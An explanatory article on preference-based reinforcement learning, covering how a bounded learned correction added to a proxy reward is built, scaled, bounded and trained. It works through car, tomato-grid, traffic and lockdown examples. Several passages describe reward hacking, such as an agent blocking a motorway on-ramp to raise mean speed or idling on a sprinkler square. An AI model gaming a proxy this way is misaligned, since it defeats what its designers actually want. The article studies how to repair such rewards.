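# Learning a bounded correction to a proxy reward from preferences

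## Proxy rewards, preferences and the idea of learning only a correction

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward. A designer usually writes the reward as a function, and the training algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as high as it can. Few tasks outside games come with a function that captures everything the designer cares about, so the designer starts with a proxy reward, an imperfect reward function that is available before anyone has given feedback. It stands in for the true reward, the function that would express what the designer wants.

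Preference-based reinforcement learning avoids the need to write a reward function by hand. People watch pairs of behaviours and pick the better one, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent trains on the fitted function. The drawback is that this takes many choices.

A newer group of methods keeps the proxy and uses the choices only to learn a correction that is added to it, often with a hard limit on the correction's size. Two teams worked out the idea at about the same time. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) applied it to robot arms and simulated walking robots in *Residual Reward Models*, a revision of *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Nabail and Rhinehart, 2025). Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, applied it to problems such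 as pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, where an agent that maximises the proxy behaves badly.

### A car, a goal and some obstacles

Cao and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a car has to drive around obstacles to reach a goal. At each time step the car is in some state, such as its position and speed, and takes an action, such as steering or braking. A policy is the rule that picks actions from states. The reward function assigns a number to each step. Their simple proxy reward is −1 when the car is within 0.1 of an obstacle, 10 when it is within 0.5 of the goal, and 0 everywhere else.

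A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one attempt, and a segment is a short excerpt from it. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Later rewards normally count for less, because the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Such a proxy can score scraping an obstacle above avoiding it, which no designer who wrote "avoid obstacles" meant. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the attempt ends when the car arrives. A car that takes a wide detour and arrives at step 100 earns 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 3.66. A car that scrapes past an obstacle at steps 25 and 26 and arrives at step 50 earns 6.05 for the arrival and loses 1.55 for the scrape, which leaves 4.50. The proxy also leaves out things that Cao and colleagues think the designer would want but would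 struggle to specify, such as a safe speed and a path on which the car loses little speed.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy reward misspecified when the best policy for the proxy earns less true return than the best policy for the true reward. An agent is reward hacking when it scores well on the training reward but badly on the true reward.

### Learning a reward from scratch

The standard method for learning a reward without a proxy comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The system shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the system drops the pair. The system fits a neural network that maps observations and actions to rewards to the answers so far, while the agent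 trains on the network's current output. The agent's new behaviour supplies new clips, and the process repeats.

Fitting needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Write R(A) for the total reward of segment A. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

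The formula depends only on the margin, R(A) − R(B). Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

For example, a person might compare two segments of equal length in which the car never reaches the goal. In segment A, the car stays clear of every obstacle and the total reward is 0. In segment B, it comes within 0.1 of an obstacle for one step and the total is −1. The margin between the totals is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. A margin of 0 gives 50%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%.

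The network's parameters then move so as to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to whatever the person chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The gradient with respect to the margin is also larger in magnitude for B (0.73 against 0.27), so surprising answers change the reward most. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, presents learning a reward from preferences as binary classification with a reward function inside the classifier.

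If the segments are equally long, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the formula's predictions, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned reward to zero mean and constant spread before training on it. Doubling every reward does change the predictions. For example, a margin of 1 becomes 2, which raises a prediction of 73% to 88%. The size of the rewards therefore encodes how consistent people's choices are under the model.

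People may not judge a segment by its summed reward. Under the car's reward, a segment that ends one step short of the goal area and a segment in which the car drives in circles both total 0. The summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but almost anyone watching would choose the one that nearly reaches the goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2022), who found that regret, roughly how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, predicts human choices better than summed reward does. They therefore compare whole trajectories, with simulated labels, because the two accounts predict the same preferences for full trajectories that start and end in the same state, at least when the environment is deterministic. Each label then covers hundreds or thousands of steps and gives little indication of which steps were bad. Cao and colleagues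 still compare segments, each 50 steps long.

Learning a reward from scratch works, but it takes many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari agents with between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task, which meant several hundred to several thousand comparisons. A forced choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and because the network starts with random weights, it has to learn even that hitting things is bad from those comparisons. The learned reward is still an approximation, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts a reward fitted to human choices as another kind of proxy.

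### Adding a correction to the proxy

The corrected reward is the proxy plus a learned function g:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(s, a) = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a) + g(s, a)$$

where s is the state and a the action. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let both terms depend on the next state as well.) Nothing else in the recipe has to change. The corrected reward goes into the Bradley-Terry formula where the learned reward used to be, and training adjusts only g. Because totals add, margins add too: the log-odds of a choice are the proxy's margin plus the correction's margin.

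Suppose the person comparing the two segments picks B, because the car took a bend recklessly fast in A but crept past the obstacle in B. The proxy's margin is 1 in favour of A. To predict B with 73% probability, the corrected margin has to be −1, so the correction has to contribute −2. A penalty of 0.1 on each of twenty fast steps in A would achieve this without changing the proxy's values for obstacles and the goal.

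Cao and colleagues introduce the split as an assumption about the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correctly write that it loses no generality, because for any true reward and any proxy, however bad, setting the correction g to the true reward minus the proxy makes the sum exact. The split becomes an assumption only when g is restricted. Cao and colleagues motivate their restriction by treating the true reward as normally distributed around the proxy, which amounts to penalising the square of the correction. In practice they instead pass g through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

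So the sum alone cannot explain why a correction should need fewer comparisons than a reward learned from scratch. The correction may need fewer because it is a simpler function. In the lockdown problem that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study, the proxy covers health and the economy but omits the political damage from restrictions, so the correction only has to add that one term. They conjecture more generally that changing the reward on a few transitions (single steps from one state to the next) may be enough to restore good behaviour.

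Learning only a correction can fail when the proxy rewards the wrong behavior. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 write a reward function for a simulated two-legged walker, and it gave up to half the maximum reward for standing still at the right height. The correction has to cancel that part of the proxy before it can add anything about walking, and doing both may not be easier than learning the whole reward from scratch.

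The other explanation is that the proxy improves behaviour before the correction has learned anything. With g at zero, the car already heads for the goal, so the first clips people see show it near obstacles and the goal, where their choices are informative, rather than twitching at the start line. Cao and colleagues add that such clips are easier for people to judge. The same mechanism can also do harm. In the traffic problem of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the proxy is mean vehicle speed, and an agent that maximises it parks autonomous cars across a motorway on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow the other cars down. Early clips from that agent would show many blocked ramps and little good merging.

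A simple way to distinguish these two explanations is to fit a correction and a from-scratch reward to the same fixed set of comparisons, so that the proxy has no influence over what people were shown. If the correction still predicts held-out choices better, it was easier to learn.

### Where the idea comes from

The same reasoning appeared first in image recognition. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) let groups of layers learn the difference between the desired output and their input, with a shortcut adding the input back. They argued that both forms should be able to represent the same functions, but that the difference might be easier to learn when the target is close to the input. On their image benchmark, a 34-layer network had an error rate of 25.0% with shortcuts and 28.5% without. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues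 (2018) applied the idea to robot control by adding a learned action to the action of an existing controller. The learned part started at zero so that a perfect controller would stay perfect. They described it as a "corrective term" when the controller is nearly right, and described the controller as a source of "hints" for exploration when it is far off. These are the two explanations above, and to tell them apart the paper included a baseline that used the controller only to guide exploration. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) emphasises exploration: the learner spends its time around the states the base policy visits and so has less to search. The attitude to the proxy comes from a different line of work, which includes *Inverse Reward Design* by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017). They treat a written reward as evidence about the intended one, interpreted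 in light of the environment the designer had in mind. If that environment had grass and dirt but no lava, the written reward is no evidence about lava, and a robot that infers a probability distribution over possible true rewards can plan to avoid it. Their method uses no comparisons and adds no term to the proxy.

The analogy with residual policies is limited because a correction to a reward, unlike a correction to an action, changes the robot's behaviour only after a policy has trained on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that small changes in a reward function can cause large changes in how the resulting policy performs, so a small correction does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Learning a correction also lacks the caution of inverse reward design. If no comparison involves lava, the preference data do not show how g should change the reward for it, and if g stays near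 zero, the corrected reward for lava stays close to the proxy's.

### What a correction is not

Learning a correction differs from fine-tuning, which takes a reward network already trained on, say, demonstrations and continues training the same weights on preferences. Fine-tuning overwrites the old reward, and Cao and colleagues found it unstable on a robot task. A correction leaves the proxy intact as a separate term, so the proxy can be a formula or a few lines of code with no weights to tune.

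A weighted sum of a fixed reward and a learned one can give different predictions from a proxy with a learned correction. Cao and colleagues draw this contrast with work by Marta and colleagues (2023), which, on their account, treats the baseline reward as a competing objective and needs hand-tuned weights to set the trade-off. If the learned term is fitted to the choices on its own, its margin for the pair of segments above is −1, which predicts the choice of B at 73%. Adding the proxy's margin of 1 with equal weight brings the total to 0, so the proxy cancels the learned preference and the prediction falls to 50%. A correction is fitted with the proxy already in the sum, so its margin becomes −2, the total is −1, and the prediction stays at 73%.

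Bounding the total reward has a different effect from bounding only the correction. If the car's total reward is passed through a tanh, the 10 for reaching the goal becomes almost exactly 1, while the −1 for a step of scraping an obstacle becomes −0.76. The goal then outweighs one step of scraping by about 1.3 to one instead of ten to one. Bounding only the correction between −1 and 1 keeps the goal's reward between 9 and 11, so the proxy's large differences remain, including any that are wrong.

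## Building the correction: inputs, scale and bound

In the design of Cao and colleagues, the correction g reads the proxy's own value as well as the state and the action:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(s, a) = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a) + g\big(s, a, r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a)\big)$$

The correction is a small neural network with three layers of 256 units and a final tanh that keeps its output between −1 and 1. The tanh maps an input of 0.1 to about 0.1, 1 to 0.76 and 3 to 0.995. The method trains three such networks as an ensemble and averages their outputs, so the result also stays between −1 and 1.

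The design comes from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which has no proxy and learns the whole reward from scratch. It uses an ensemble of three networks of the same size, which also end in a tanh. Cao and colleagues build on the public PEBBLE code and use PEBBLE as their main baseline, so the tanh alone cannot explain why one method does better than the other. Cao and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.003 for the reward networks in their main text but 0.0003, the PEBBLE value, in an appendix, so it is unclear which they used.

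The same tanh restricts a correction far more than it restricts a reward learned from scratch. Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so any reward function with a finite range can be rescaled to fit between −1 and 1. A correction can't be rescaled independently, because the proxy sets the scale.

### Why the proxy's value is an input

When g already takes the full state and action as input, the proxy's value adds no information, because the network could in principle compute it, but including it makes some corrections easier to learn. Suppose the car's proxy has an obstacle penalty and a goal reward that are both twice as large as they should be. The right correction is then minus half the proxy. With the proxy's value as an input, the network can express this with little more than one weight. Without it, the network has to learn the locations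 of the obstacles and the goal from comparisons.

In some tasks the robot has only camera images. A separate network, called an encoder, turns the images into features for g. Cao and colleagues compute the proxy from the arm's readings of its own position and from the initial layout of the workspace, so the proxy's value can contain information that the image features lack, such as an exact distance.

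Using the proxy's value as an input can also lead the network to learn the wrong correction. Suppose that in the early clips the car reaches the goal only by driving recklessly, and people reject those clips. The network can fit their choices by subtracting reward whenever the proxy's value is 10. It would then penalise careful arrivals too, until people compare clips that include them. Cao and colleagues report no experiment that removes this input, so its contribution is unknown.

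### Putting the proxy on the correction's scale

A correction between −1 and 1 does little to a proxy that varies by hundreds, which Cao and colleagues describe as "uncorrectable". At the other extreme, a proxy that varies by thousandths is "drowned out": the learned term dominates the sum, and the method becomes learning from scratch under another name. They therefore normalise the proxy first, but they give two different formulas, one in the main text and one in an appendix:

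$$N_{\text{main}}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon} \qquad\qquad N_{\text{appendix}}(x) = \frac{x}{\max(1, \sigma)}$$

Here x is the proxy's value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The main-text formula shifts and rescales the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The appendix formula doesn't shift the proxy, and can shrink it but never enlarge it. A proxy with a standard deviation of 0.001 therefore stays as it is, so this formula doesn't keep it from being drowned out.

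The results also depend on which steps supply the mean and standard deviation. The table applies both formulas to the car's proxy, using early and later data. Each set has 1,000 recorded steps, 20 of them near an obstacle. The car never reaches the goal in the early set but spends 10 steps there in the later one.

| Type of step | Raw proxy | Main text, early data | Appendix, early data | Main text, later data | Appendix, later data |
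|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Near an obstacle | −1 | −7.0 | −1 | −1.07 | −0.99 |
| At the goal | 10 | 71.6 | 10 | 9.85 | 9.93 |

With early data, the main-text formula increases a penalty that the correction could have cancelled to seven times the correction's limit. With later data, the two formulas give nearly the same result, but the reward for reaching the goal is still about 10. Normalising to a standard deviation of 1 doesn't keep every value near 1, and it leaves rare, large rewards almost unchanged.

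A designer can avoid the problem by giving the proxy a fixed range. Cao and colleagues do this with the proxies that a language model wrote for their camera-based tasks. For the button-pressing task, the proxy is 2 × clip(1 − d/d₀, 0, 1) − 1, where d is the gripper's distance from the goal, d₀ is that distance at the start, and clip limits 1 − d/d₀ to between 0 and 1. The proxy is −1 at the start, 0 halfway and 1 at the goal, so a correction with a limit of 1 can cancel it anywhere.

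The proxy's scale and the bound on the correction are largely a single choice. Dividing the proxy by 10 and keeping the correction within 1 gives the same policy rankings as using the original proxy with a correction ten times as large, because every total is divided by 10. The two setups differ only in the preference model's predictions, which are less confident when the totals are smaller.

### When subtracting the mean matters

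Subtracting a constant from the proxy does not affect the fit, because the two segments in a comparison are equally long. It also does not affect the agent when all episodes are equally long, as in the robot-arm tasks of Cao and colleagues, where each episode lasts 500 steps.

Subtracting the proxy's average can change the agent's behaviour when an episode may end early. Suppose the proxy is minus the car's distance from the goal, and the episode ends on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at a distance of 1 forever earns −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100, whereas arriving on the next step earns 0, so the car should arrive. If the proxy averages −5 over the recorded steps, subtracting that average adds 5 to the reward at every step. Staying at a distance of 1 then earns 4 a step, for a discounted total of 400, while arriving earns 5 once, so the best policy is to stop just short of the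 goal.

The appendix formula avoids this particular mistake, but the correction can bring it back. The comparisons don't fix g's average level either, so training can produce an average of 0.5 or −0.5 per step with the same loss. Over an endless episode, 0.5 per step gives a discounted return of 50, which an agent loses by finishing. In tasks that can end early, a designer should therefore also fix the correction's average level, for instance by including comparisons between attempts of different lengths.

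### A squared penalty and a tanh bound

The squared penalty follows from Bayes' rule and the assumption of Cao and colleagues that the true reward is normally distributed around the proxy. Write τ for the standard deviation of that distribution, which expresses how far from the truth the designer expects the proxy to be. The most probable reward, given people's choices, is then the one that minimises

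$$\text{loss} + \frac{g^2}{2\tau^2}$$

with one such penalty for each state and action, which makes large corrections costly. They call training with a tanh instead akin to this derivation, but within its cap the tanh doesn't favour small values over large ones.

A small example shows how differently a penalty and a tanh can limit the correction. A person compares a single step A with an alternative whose reward is not in question. The proxy puts A ahead by 1, but the person chooses the alternative. If g is the correction to A, the loss is log(1 + e^(1+g)), which keeps falling as g becomes more negative. With a penalty of g²/2, which corresponds to τ = 1, the total is lowest at g = −0.60. A still comes out ahead, by 0.40, because one answer is weak evidence against the proxy. With a tanh and no penalty, nothing offsets the falling loss, so training keeps pushing g towards −1.

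If ten people make the same comparison and all reject A, the penalised correction moves to −2.24, which puts the alternative ahead by 1.24 and predicts that 78% of people choose it. The capped correction cannot go below −1 however many people reject A, so the two options are still tied and the prediction is 50%. The penalty counts once while every answer adds another term to the loss, so enough answers can outweigh the penalty.

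A penalty and a tanh cap also differ on behaviour that nobody has compared. A penalty applied to that behaviour pulls the correction to zero, so the reward there is just the proxy. With a tanh, the correction is whatever value the network extrapolates, anywhere between −1 and 1. In Bayesian terms, a cap corresponds to a prior under which all corrections within the limit are equally likely and larger ones are impossible, which differs from a normal prior centred on the proxy.

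Training with a tanh has the side effect of making corrections somewhat slow to change. Networks with small initial weights produce corrections near zero at first, and many stay there if training is short. The tanh also flattens near the cap. Its slope is 1 at an output of 0, about 0.10 at 0.95 and 0.02 at 0.99. If early answers push a correction close to the cap, it therefore responds slowly to later answers that contradict them, whether the correction was good or mistaken.

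A designer could use both a penalty and a cap. The penalty would keep the correction near zero when there is no evidence for it, and the cap would limit the damage from a run of bad labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add penalties to the loss. Cao and colleagues do not compare their tanh with the penalty they derived, so their results cannot show which is better.

### How far a bounded correction can reach

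Let c be the bound, so that g lies between −c and c. Cao and colleagues use c = 1. Over a 50-step segment, the correction can add or subtract at most 50c, so it can change the difference between two segments' totals by up to 100c. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of only 3 gives a 95% probability that a person prefers the segment with the higher total. The correction can shift the margin by 3 by adding 0.03 to every step of one segment and subtracting 0.03 from every step of the other. A bound of 1 will therefore seldom stop the correction from matching a person's choice, although it can still affect how confident the prediction is.

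The bound has more influence on which steps the correction changes. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 10 to the car's reward at one step of segment A, while the rest of A is just as good as segment B. Cancelling the error would mean subtracting 10 at that step, but the correction can subtract at most 1. To make the segments' totals equal, training has to offset the other 9 at other steps, for example by lowering the reward for the remaining 49 steps of A and raising it for the 50 steps of B by about 0.09 each. The reward for ordinary driving is then wrong, even in attempts where the sensor works.

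For whole policies, the discount factor matters. A correction of c at every step adds up to

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1 - \gamma}$$

which is 100c when γ is 0.99. The correction can raise one policy's return by that much and lower another's by the same amount. Two policies can therefore change order only if their proxy returns differ by less than 2c/(1 − γ), or 200c. If the gap is larger, no set of human choices can reverse it.

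The correction reaches this maximum only if the two policies never take the same action in the same state. Where their behaviour overlaps, the correction adds the same amount to both. If they behave identically for half of their discounted time, the reach falls to 100c.

The bounded correction can easily reverse the proxy's ranking of the two routes in the car example. The proxy gave 4.50 to the route that scrapes past an obstacle and 3.66 to the clean detour. A correction of −1 on each of the two scraping steps, and nowhere else, lowers the scraping route's total by 1.55 after discounting, to 2.95, which is below the detour's.

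On a normalised proxy, c = 1 is quite a loose limit. If one policy earns one standard deviation above the proxy's average on every step and another earns one below it, their returns differ by 200, the largest gap that a correction bounded by 1 can close. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the final policy resembles the one that the proxy alone would produce.

The bound can still be too tight in one place. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 3 for staying in a state whose true reward is 0, and gives 0 everywhere else. With c = 1, the correction can lower the reward for that state only to 2 per visit, so an agent that stays there forever collects at least 200. Raising the reward on every other step by 1 gives the alternatives at most 100, so staying remains the best policy. A bonus of 3 that the agent can collect only once is much less of a problem, because an extra 1 on four steps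 of a better route outweighs it. Bounded corrections are weakest against errors that the agent can exploit repeatedly, and an agent that maximises its return tends to find those errors.

A bounded correction can fix a proxy with the wrong sign only if the proxy's values are small enough relative to the bound c. Turning a value x into −x takes a correction of −2x, so x can be no larger than c/2 in size. Reversing the order of two steps requires only that their values differ by less than 2c. If a negated proxy gives the worst step 5 and the best step −5, a correction within 1 can only change these to 4 and −4. Cao and colleagues trained robots successfully with a negated proxy, but they report that the correction grew larger than the proxy during training. Under their cap, this can happen only if the proxy's values are below 1.

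### Limiting the form of the correction instead of its size

A different kind of limit guarantees that the added reward cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions have this property. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to the next state s′ add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

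The potential might be minus the distance from the goal, in which case the car receives a reward for getting closer and pays it back when it moves away. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) includes a short derivation of why this is safe. When the added rewards are discounted and summed along a trajectory, the potential of every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the ends survive:

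$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. What remains depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control. If starting states are random, every policy's expected return falls by their average potential, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) sets out. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in some environment, so a designer who doesn't know the environment has to use this form to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

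The agent can still receive large rewards at individual steps. If the car drives back and forth between a state with potential 0 and one with potential 10, it receives 9.9 on the way there and −10 on the way back. Discounting the second reward by 0.99 makes it −9.9, so the loop adds up to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common simplification that a cycle produces no added reward. Some cycles give a positive reward at every step, but looping gives the agent no advantage because every other policy receives the same discounted total.

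A constant bonus is a special case of potential shaping, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, because setting the potential of every state to −k/(1 − γ) adds exactly k to each step. However, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the guarantee requires a potential of zero in any state that ends the episode. A constant potential breaks that rule, which is why the car hovered near the goal. Following the rule would raise the bonus on the final step from 5 to 5/(1 − 0.99), or 500, to make up for the later bonuses the car gives up by arriving. Arriving would then earn 500 and hovering 400, the same difference of 100 as before the shift.

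For a learned correction, the guarantee is mostly a drawback. If the best policy for the proxy is a bad one, a correction made only of potential differences leaves it the best policy, however large the correction is. The correction can still change how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these rewards has the same effect on several learning algorithms as changing their initial estimates of each action's value. Better initial estimates help the agent find the best policy for the proxy, but that doesn't help if the policy is bad, such as one that parks cars across a motorway ramp.

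Potential differences affect comparisons between short segments, because segments can start and end in different states. The car's proxy gives the same score to a segment that approaches the goal and one that circles. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and we ignore the discount, driving from a distance of 6 to a distance of 1 scores 5 and circling scores 0, which matches the order most people would choose. A learned correction can therefore predict choices better without changing the best policy, so accuracy on segment comparisons alone doesn't show whether the correction has repaired the proxy.

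The potential form may be more useful for the proxy than for the correction. The robot-arm proxies of Cao and colleagues include minus the distance between the gripper and the object, added at every step, so an arm that waits beside the object keeps receiving the term's highest value. Using the same distance as a potential would reward the approach once and give no extra reward for waiting. Proxies with no obvious potential are harder to convert. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a general method in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change the best policy, and proposed fading out the added reward during training instead. With either approach, the proxy would guide early exploration and people's choices alone would determine the goal. The learned term would then have to represent the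 whole task, which gives up the advantage of learning only what the proxy gets wrong.

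## Choosing which behaviours to compare

A correction learns from the differences between two behaviours, so anything they share has no effect on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show why this matters with a small grid world in which an agent should water every tomato. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The proxy also rewards standing on a sprinkler square, from which all the tomatoes look watered, so the policy that maximises the proxy is to walk to the sprinkler and stay there.

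Suppose a person compares two attempts by this policy, and the agent reaches the sprinkler at the same step in both. Lowering the sprinkler's reward reduces both totals equally and leaves the predicted choice unchanged, so training on the person's answer doesn't lower it. The attempts differ only in how many tomatoes the agent passed on the way. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their version of Cao and colleagues' method in this grid, the preferred attempts tended to be those in which the agent passed more of the three tomatoes near the route. The correction raised the reward around those tomatoes, the next policy returned to them, and the agent never explored the tomatoes in the top half of the grid. Performance stayed poor even after many comparisons.

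On robot arms, comparisons among the agent's own behaviours can be enough. Cao and colleagues tested a negated proxy, which rewards an arm for keeping away from the object. Within 50,000 steps, or about 500 comparisons, the corrected reward agreed with the true reward on nearly every pair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robot results are good because the proxies already produce meaningful progress, but that can't explain success with a negated one. A likelier explanation is that an arm moving clumsily is sometimes nearer the object and sometimes further away, so people comparing its segments can see that nearer is better. Comparing an agent with itself works if its behaviour happens to vary in the respect that the proxy gets wrong, which it doesn't in the grid, where no attempt goes near the missing tomatoes.

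### Segments from the agent's own experience

Cao and colleagues train their agents with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and keeps learning from them. In Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, their procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent acts for 5,000 steps, and the buffer records each step with its proxy value and its corrected reward.
2. The method draws 50 pairs of 50-step segments from the buffer, and a person or a script picks the better one in each pair.
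3. The correction trains on random batches of all the answers so far.
4. The method recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer, since the stored rewards came from an older correction.
5. The agent continues learning from the updated buffer, and the cycle repeats.

This adds up to 5,000 comparisons on most of the arm tasks and 10,000 on the one where the arm sweeps a puck into a hole. The two-legged walking robot needs only 500 and the four-legged one only 1,000, in batches of 50 every 20,000 or 30,000 steps. A study with five volunteers used 20 comparisons every 10,000 steps, for a total of 400.

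The buffer can hold behaviour from many versions of the policy, so a pair may compare an early, clumsy attempt with a later one. The from-scratch baseline PEBBLE gets extra variety from an opening phase in which the agent seeks out unfamiliar states. Cao and colleagues skip that phase and rely on the proxy to produce useful early segments. When they set the proxy to zero everywhere, their method initially performed worse than PEBBLE. They attribute this to the missing phase.

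Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a narrower version in the tomato grid, and it failed. They drew whole trajectories only from the current policy and chose the pairs on which an ensemble of three corrections disagreed most. A buffer that also held older, more random behaviour might have included a few visits to the missing tomatoes. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against comparing trajectories from a single policy than against the procedure Cao and colleagues used.

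### Trajectories from a reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead compare the agent with a reference policy, a known policy that need not be good. In the lockdown problem, it imitates government strategies from the COVID-19 pandemic. For insulin dosing, it imitates a handful of demonstrations by a hand-tuned controller, and for traffic, a handful by a model of human driving. In the grid, it is a policy trained to water only a few of the tomatoes. Each round has five steps:

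1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward, which in the first round is just the proxy.
2. Run this policy k times and the reference policy k times, recording full trajectories.
3. Compare every trajectory from the trained policy with every trajectory from the reference policy.
4. Reset the correction to random weights and fit it to all the answers collected so far.
5. Return to step 1 with the new corrected reward.

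The loss in step 4 adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy. One discourages any correction to a pair that the proxy already ranks as the person did. The other applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly and discourages changing the reward of the behaviour the person preferred, so training mainly lowers the reward of the rejected one. In the tomato grid, each early pair now compares a behaviour in which the agent stands at the sprinkler with one in which it waters a few tomatoes. The sprinkler's reward no longer cancels between the two behaviours, and the preference answers count as evidence against it.

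### The cost of k² comparisons

Pairing k trajectories with k others gives k² comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose k partly to limit how often they had to train a new policy, which made for large batches:

| Problem | k | Trajectories per round | Comparisons per round | Independent differences in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid, traffic | 19 | 38 | 361 | 37 |
| Insulin dosing | 39 | 78 | 1,521 | 77 |
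| Lockdowns | 79 | 158 | 6,241 | 157 |

One round of the lockdown problem takes more preference labels than Cao and colleagues use in a whole training run on most of their arm tasks. Each label also covers much more behaviour. A lockdown trajectory is 192 steps long and a traffic trajectory is 300. Insulin trajectories run to 5,760 steps, which the method cuts into three parts to save memory. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulate the labels because collecting so many from experts would be too expensive.

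The comparisons in a round aren't independent, because each trajectory appears in k of them. If one of the agent's 19 attempts goes unusually badly, it affects 19 answers. The Bradley-Terry model uses only each trajectory's return, so 2k − 1 differences between returns determine all k² probabilities, as the last column of the table shows. Repeated comparisons of the same trajectories average out random answers, but the person sees no new behaviour. If the answers had no noise, about 150 well-chosen comparisons, fewer than half of the round's 361, would be enough to rank all 38 trajectories.

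A fairer measure of human effort would count both answers and distinct trajectories. Spreading 361 comparisons over several hundred trajectories covers more behaviour for the same number of answers, but leaves each trajectory's return less certain.

### One comparison may be enough, or none

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use two small decision problems to show where comparing with a reference policy works and where it fails. In each, the agent makes a single choice among a few actions, and the labels have no noise. The numbers below are made up but reproduce the reported behaviour. The reference policy always takes action 2.

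| Action | Proxy reward | True reward, problem A | True reward, problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (reference) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In problem A, an agent trained on the proxy takes action 1. The person compares it with action 2 and prefers action 2. The correction lowers the reward for action 1 from 10 to just below 1 and doesn't change the rewards for the other actions. Action 4, the best action, now has the highest corrected reward, so one comparison was enough to find it.

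A method that picks pairs uniformly at random cannot lower action 1's reward until it picks a pair that includes action 1. With n actions, a pair includes action 1 with probability 2/n, so this takes n/2 comparisons on average, or 2 for 4 actions and 500 for 1,000. Always including the action that the agent currently favours avoids this delay. In problem A, comparing action 1 with any other action would have worked as well as comparing it with action 2.

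The result also depends on the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy, adjusting each action's reward separately, would raise action 2's reward as fast as it lowered action 1's. The two rewards would meet at 5.5, and by then action 2's would have passed action 4's. The agent would then choose action 2, as the reference policy does, so the next round would compare action 2 with itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw a similar result in the tomato grid, where ordinary cross-entropy led the agent to the reference policy's tomatoes and the agent stopped exploring.

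Problem B starts the same way, and after one comparison the agent takes action 4. The next comparison is between action 4 and action 2. The person prefers action 4, which agrees with the proxy, so this comparison shows no error to correct. Every later round repeats the comparison, with the same result. The agent earns 5, which is more than the reference policy's 2 but less than the 8 available from action 3.

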